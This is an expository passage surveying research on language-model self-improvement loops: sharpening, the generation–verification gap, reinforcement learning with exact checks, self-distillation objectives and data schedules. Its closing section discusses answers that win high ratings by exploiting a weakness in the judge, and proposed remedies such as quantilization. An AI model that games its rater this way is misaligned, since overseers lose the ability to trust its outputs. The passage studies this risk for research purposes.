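The distance task is less straightforward because one of its questions leads back to itself. To find the first point on the route from x to y, the program asks the model that same question, compares the reply with a second reply or a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to y. The earlier example, in which two questions copy each other's answers, had two stable solutions. Here, false distances around a circle of points cannot all be consistent with one another, because each step adds one to the distance, and the random neighbours keep introducing alternatives. As before, the programmer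 supplied the feature that makes the process end at the correct answers.

People would have to break down the questions that no program can divide. Christiano and colleagues sketch how someone might compare two designs for a public transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, and then about particular routes or the interest rate on a loan. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how to weigh distant costs against immediate ones. They argue that the division need not be efficient, since ten copies of the model that together do only 10% better than one still give it something to learn. That improvement is enough for another round, but it doesn't determine how much repeated rounds can improve the model.

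### Concentrating on answers the model already gives

Many training methods for language models use a simpler loop. The model writes several answers to a question, scores them itself, and then trains on the highest-scoring ones. Sampling and scoring are the amplification step, and training is the distillation step. It is puzzling that this helps, since the loop adds no new information.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain self-improvement as "sharpening". A model may give a good answer some probability but not usually produce it, and training can raise that probability. In their theory, an answer's score is simply the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

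Finding the most probable answer can be hard because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each answer starting with A has a probability of 20%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most probable next token starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Ten random samples include that answer 99% of the time, and it is then the sample to which the model gives the highest probability.

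How many samples this takes depends on coverage, which here concerns answers as well as questions. Let π be the starting model and y*(x) its most probable answer to the question x. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

C = average over x of 1 / π(y*(x) | x).

For a single question, it takes 1/π samples on average to get y*. A few difficult questions can dominate C. If y* has a probability of 50% on half the questions and 0.1% on the rest, C is 501. In the worst case, C is as large as the number of possible answers, which grows exponentially with their length.

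Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for one round in which the model trains on the best of several samples. A question counts as a failure if the trained model gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less. With n questions and about N samples for each, the share of failures is, up to constant factors, at most

log(|Π|/ρ) / (δ·n) + C/N,

where |Π| is the number of models in the class and ρ is the chance that the guarantee does not hold. The first term comes from distillation and shrinks with more questions. The second comes from the search and shrinks with more samples per question. The proof also assumes representational sufficiency for the best-of-several answers.

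A matching lower bound shows that, for some model classes, no method that only draws samples and reads their probabilities can avoid the dependence on C. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid it, but only if the model class has additional structure.

The guarantee does not ensure that y* is correct. If a model answers 7 × 8 with 54 in 40% of cases and with 56 in 35%, exact sharpening makes it answer 54 every time. Further rounds change nothing because all its samples then agree. The fixed point is the starting model's most likely answer, so the loop is useful to the extent that such answers tend to be right.

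Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that the most probable of 50 sampled answers was often better than the answer produced by picking the most probable token at each step. For one small model, correct answers to mathematics questions were noticeably more probable than wrong ones. In some cases they also trained the model on the selected answers, and it kept a significant gain.

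A similar endpoint appears when each generation of models learns from the one before. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues analyse a chain of idealised learners that all start with the same probabilities for a set of possible rules. Each learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule on examples from its predecessor, picks the most probable rule and generates examples for its successor. The chain converges to a rule whose initial probability is a maximum, possibly only a local one, among the rules that an outside filter permits. If two rules are equally good but one starts out slightly more probable, the other disappears. Real models satisfy these assumptions only approximately, but in this analysis only the filter can remove a bad rule that the learners favoured from the start.

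### The gap between generating and checking

Instead of relying on probabilities, a designer can prompt the model to check its own answers. Checking is often easier than answering, as with a Sudoku puzzle. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a loop can gain from this difference. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers by an outside standard, such as the share that are correct. The generation–verification gap is

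gap = J(f's answers after filtering) − J(f).

If distillation loses at most ε of the filtered answers' quality, one round improves the model by at least gap − ε. The outside standard is used only to measure the gap, not within the loop.

The gap between accuracy before and after filtering can close before every answer is right. For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its checks accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Filtering then raises accuracy to 57%, a gap of 17 points. If distillation is exact and the checks stay the same, each round doubles the odds of a correct answer, so accuracy rises to 73% and then 84% over the next two rounds.

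If the checks on a second question accept the wrong answer twice as often as the correct one, accuracy falls from 40% to 25%, then 14%, then 8%. As the answers to each question become uniform, filtering changes them less, and the gap vanishes whether the surviving answer is right or wrong.

After three rounds of training, average accuracy on the two questions has risen from 40% to 46%, but the chance that ten attempts at the second question include a correct answer has fallen from 99% to 55%.

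Song and colleagues observed this pattern in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. They measured diversity by pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in k attempts. Pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. They suggest that the models fail to recognise rare correct answers and may converge on wrong ones.

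Some of the apparent progress came only from learning to write answers in the format the test required. This is why two of the models scored higher after the first round than their filtered training answers should have allowed.

The gap also varies greatly by task. These are results for one family of models, in percentage points:

| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
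|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

The puzzles were 4 by 4 Sudokus, which a person can check quickly. Yet only the largest model in this family gained from checking its own solutions, and its accuracy nearly tripled. A model may be unable to check answers even when checking is easier in theory than solving. Combining different checks can help. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one method produced a gap of 5.3 points and another 2.8, but accepting only answers that passed both produced a gap of 7.7.

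For trivia, Song and colleagues reason that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. A later paper, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), qualifies this. Davidson and colleagues taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as which made-up drug cures a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and in most of them the gap closed as both abilities approached their maximum. The two studies measure different things, because Davidson and colleagues mainly gave the models true and false statements to judge, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, where any errors are ones the model itself found plausible.

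Davidson and colleagues also replaced some facts with new versions. The models then stated the new answer when asked, but still confirmed the old one too. A loop that used such a model to filter its training data would let both answers through. Further training on unrelated facts damaged the models' ability to state facts more than their ability to confirm them, so in that case checking could help recover lost answers. The training loss did not reveal when there was a gap between stating and confirming, so a designer would have to test for it directly.

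### Whether exact checks take a model further

Mathematics and programming offer better checks. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code on test cases, and reinforcement learning can then reward correct attempts. The developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 said this training produced new ways of reasoning, as self-play had produced new strategies in Go.

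Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with their base models, again using pass@k. With one attempt per question, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In another comparison, the trained model started with a lead of nearly 30% but fell behind as k increased.

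Two problems are enough to produce such a crossing. Suppose the base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 50%.

A model that makes many attempts can reach a correct answer by a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics test. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where code has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues conclude from their analysis of probabilities that the base models could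 already produce the trained models' solutions.

The opposing argument is that whether a model could "already" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, which gives every winning line some probability, so by a loose enough standard its first network could already play everything it later learned. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would include a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. They use a limit of 128 to 1,024 attempts because that many are practical to sample. By this standard, raising the probability of a solution from one in a million to one in two would count as new ability, but raising it from one in a hundred would not, even though the training works the same way in both cases. The dispute is therefore about how far training moves probability in practice, which may depend on the length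 and method of training.

Yue and colleagues describe a limit of current methods, which they tested on models with up to 32 billion parameters. They think larger training runs, better exploration or interaction over several turns might overcome it. They also find that training on a stronger model's answers does extend what a model can solve. In that case, the target contains solutions that the model's own samples rarely or never include.

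Limited coverage can explain the narrowing. A reward can reinforce only the solutions that the model samples, and training that concentrates on the frequent ones makes the rare ones even rarer. The cause cannot be a missing outside standard, because an exact check is the kind of standard the optimality proof needs.

A method from June 2026 is meant to counter this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that their training objective maximises a lower bound on a measure of success that they connect with better pass@k at every k. In tests on four sciences with an 8-billion-parameter model, the method generally achieved a better best-of-16 score than an earlier method, whose score in biology fell markedly after about 100 training steps. These results compare two training methods at 16 attempts, so they leave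 open the disputed question of how the trained model compares with the base model at a hundred or more.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

Agrawal and colleagues designed their method to repair a fault in self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as an error message or a worked solution, and the student learns to give the same answers without it. This information replaces search as the amplification step. Imitating a teacher that does better than the student would seem bound to help.

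Agrawal and colleagues prove that it need not. A common training objective measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the student's average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability). In their setting with a single choice among three actions, a small step that reduces this quantity can lower the student's reward. The following numbers show how:

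| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 39% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 49% | 47% |

The teacher's average reward is 0.505 and the student's is 0.35. They differ most on the mediocre action, which the teacher almost never takes. The step therefore sharply lowers the student's probability of taking that action. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad action, which the student already took often, so the student's average reward falls to 0.33.

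In this example the setback would be temporary if the teacher didn't change, because enough steps would make the student identical to it. But in self-distillation the teacher is the student model with extra information, so a worse student can mean a worse teacher in the next round. Agrawal and colleagues propose forward cross-entropy, an objective that averages over the teacher's choices instead of the student's. With this objective, a small step moves each probability a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, and the average reward rises to about 0.37.

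Training can also converge to a fixed point that is worse than another policy the same student could represent. When a model writes an answer token by token, an early choice affects which situations arise later. Common methods ignore this and correct each token only for its own mismatch with the teacher. Agrawal and colleagues construct a problem with two steps, three actions and a student with two adjustable parameters, in which this shortcut converges to an average reward of 1/3, even though the teacher's information is available throughout. Training that also accounts for later mismatches reaches 2/5. The example proves that such failures exist, but it doesn't show how often they occur in large models.

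### Fixed and growing amounts of data

Even a loop with a reliable filter and a correct objective can stop short of the optimum if it uses the same amount of data in every round. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that generates examples, keeps each with a probability equal to its score from an external reward model, and trains on those it keeps.

In their simplest case, a model generates numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ. Suppose the variance is 1 and the filter keeps a number x with probability exp(−x²/4), so that the best value of θ is 0. The numbers that pass the filter have an average of 2θ/3, so each round removes a third of the error. But each round trains the model on only n of these numbers, and their average varies by chance. If n is 10 in every round, θ keeps moving around 0 at a typical distance of 0.35. With n = 1,000, the distance is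 0.035.

If n grows, the random error shrinks from round to round. Yang and colleagues prove that the best schedule in this case, for a fixed total budget, increases n by half each round. Large samples are wasted on early rounds because later rounds shrink early errors. Twenty rounds of this schedule, starting from θ = 1 and n = 10, use about 66,000 numbers and leave a typical error of about 0.01. Splitting the same total equally across the rounds leaves an error of about 0.02.

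They prove a more general version for models that take one gradient step per round, under some regularity conditions on the loss and the reward. If the amount of data per round stays constant, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the average reward falls short of the optimum by a margin that more rounds don't remove. If the amount grows, the reward comes as close to the optimum as desired with high probability, and increasing the data on a suitable exponential schedule makes the shortfall shrink exponentially. Growing schedules also did better than constant ones in experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning.

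The optimum in these theorems is the highest average score from the reward model. If that model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, more data will bring the loop closer to producing it. Replacing the reward model with an amplified copy of the model being trained doesn't remove the problem. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, considers a loop in which the amplified system rates candidate answers. He argues that with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, the model converges to the answer the amplified system rates highest, whether it learns by reinforcement or by imitating a person who searches all possible answers. Commenters Wei Dai and Rohin Shah object that the second method isn't really imitation, because if the amplified system searches only a few answers, perhaps for safety, a faithful copy should do the same.

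Like Hubinger, Wei Dai worries about answers that get a high rating only because they exploit a weakness in the judge. Suppose one sampled answer in a million is like this. A thousand samples would have about a 0.1% chance of including one, but ten million would almost certainly include one, and training would then make such answers more common. Increasing the number of samples therefore removes random error but also makes this failure more likely. He suggests that instead of strictly maximising the rating, the system might use quantilization, which picks at random from the highest-rated fraction of answers.

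William_S agrees that the problem exists and suggests two possible solutions, though he doesn't claim to have worked out either. The judge might reject so many doubtful answers that no harmful one gets through, but it would also reject good ones. Or it might spend more computation on each answer as the number of samples grows, which works if some finite amount of computation is enough to expose every bad answer. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for the second solution, because exposing their flaws can take more computation than anyone has available.
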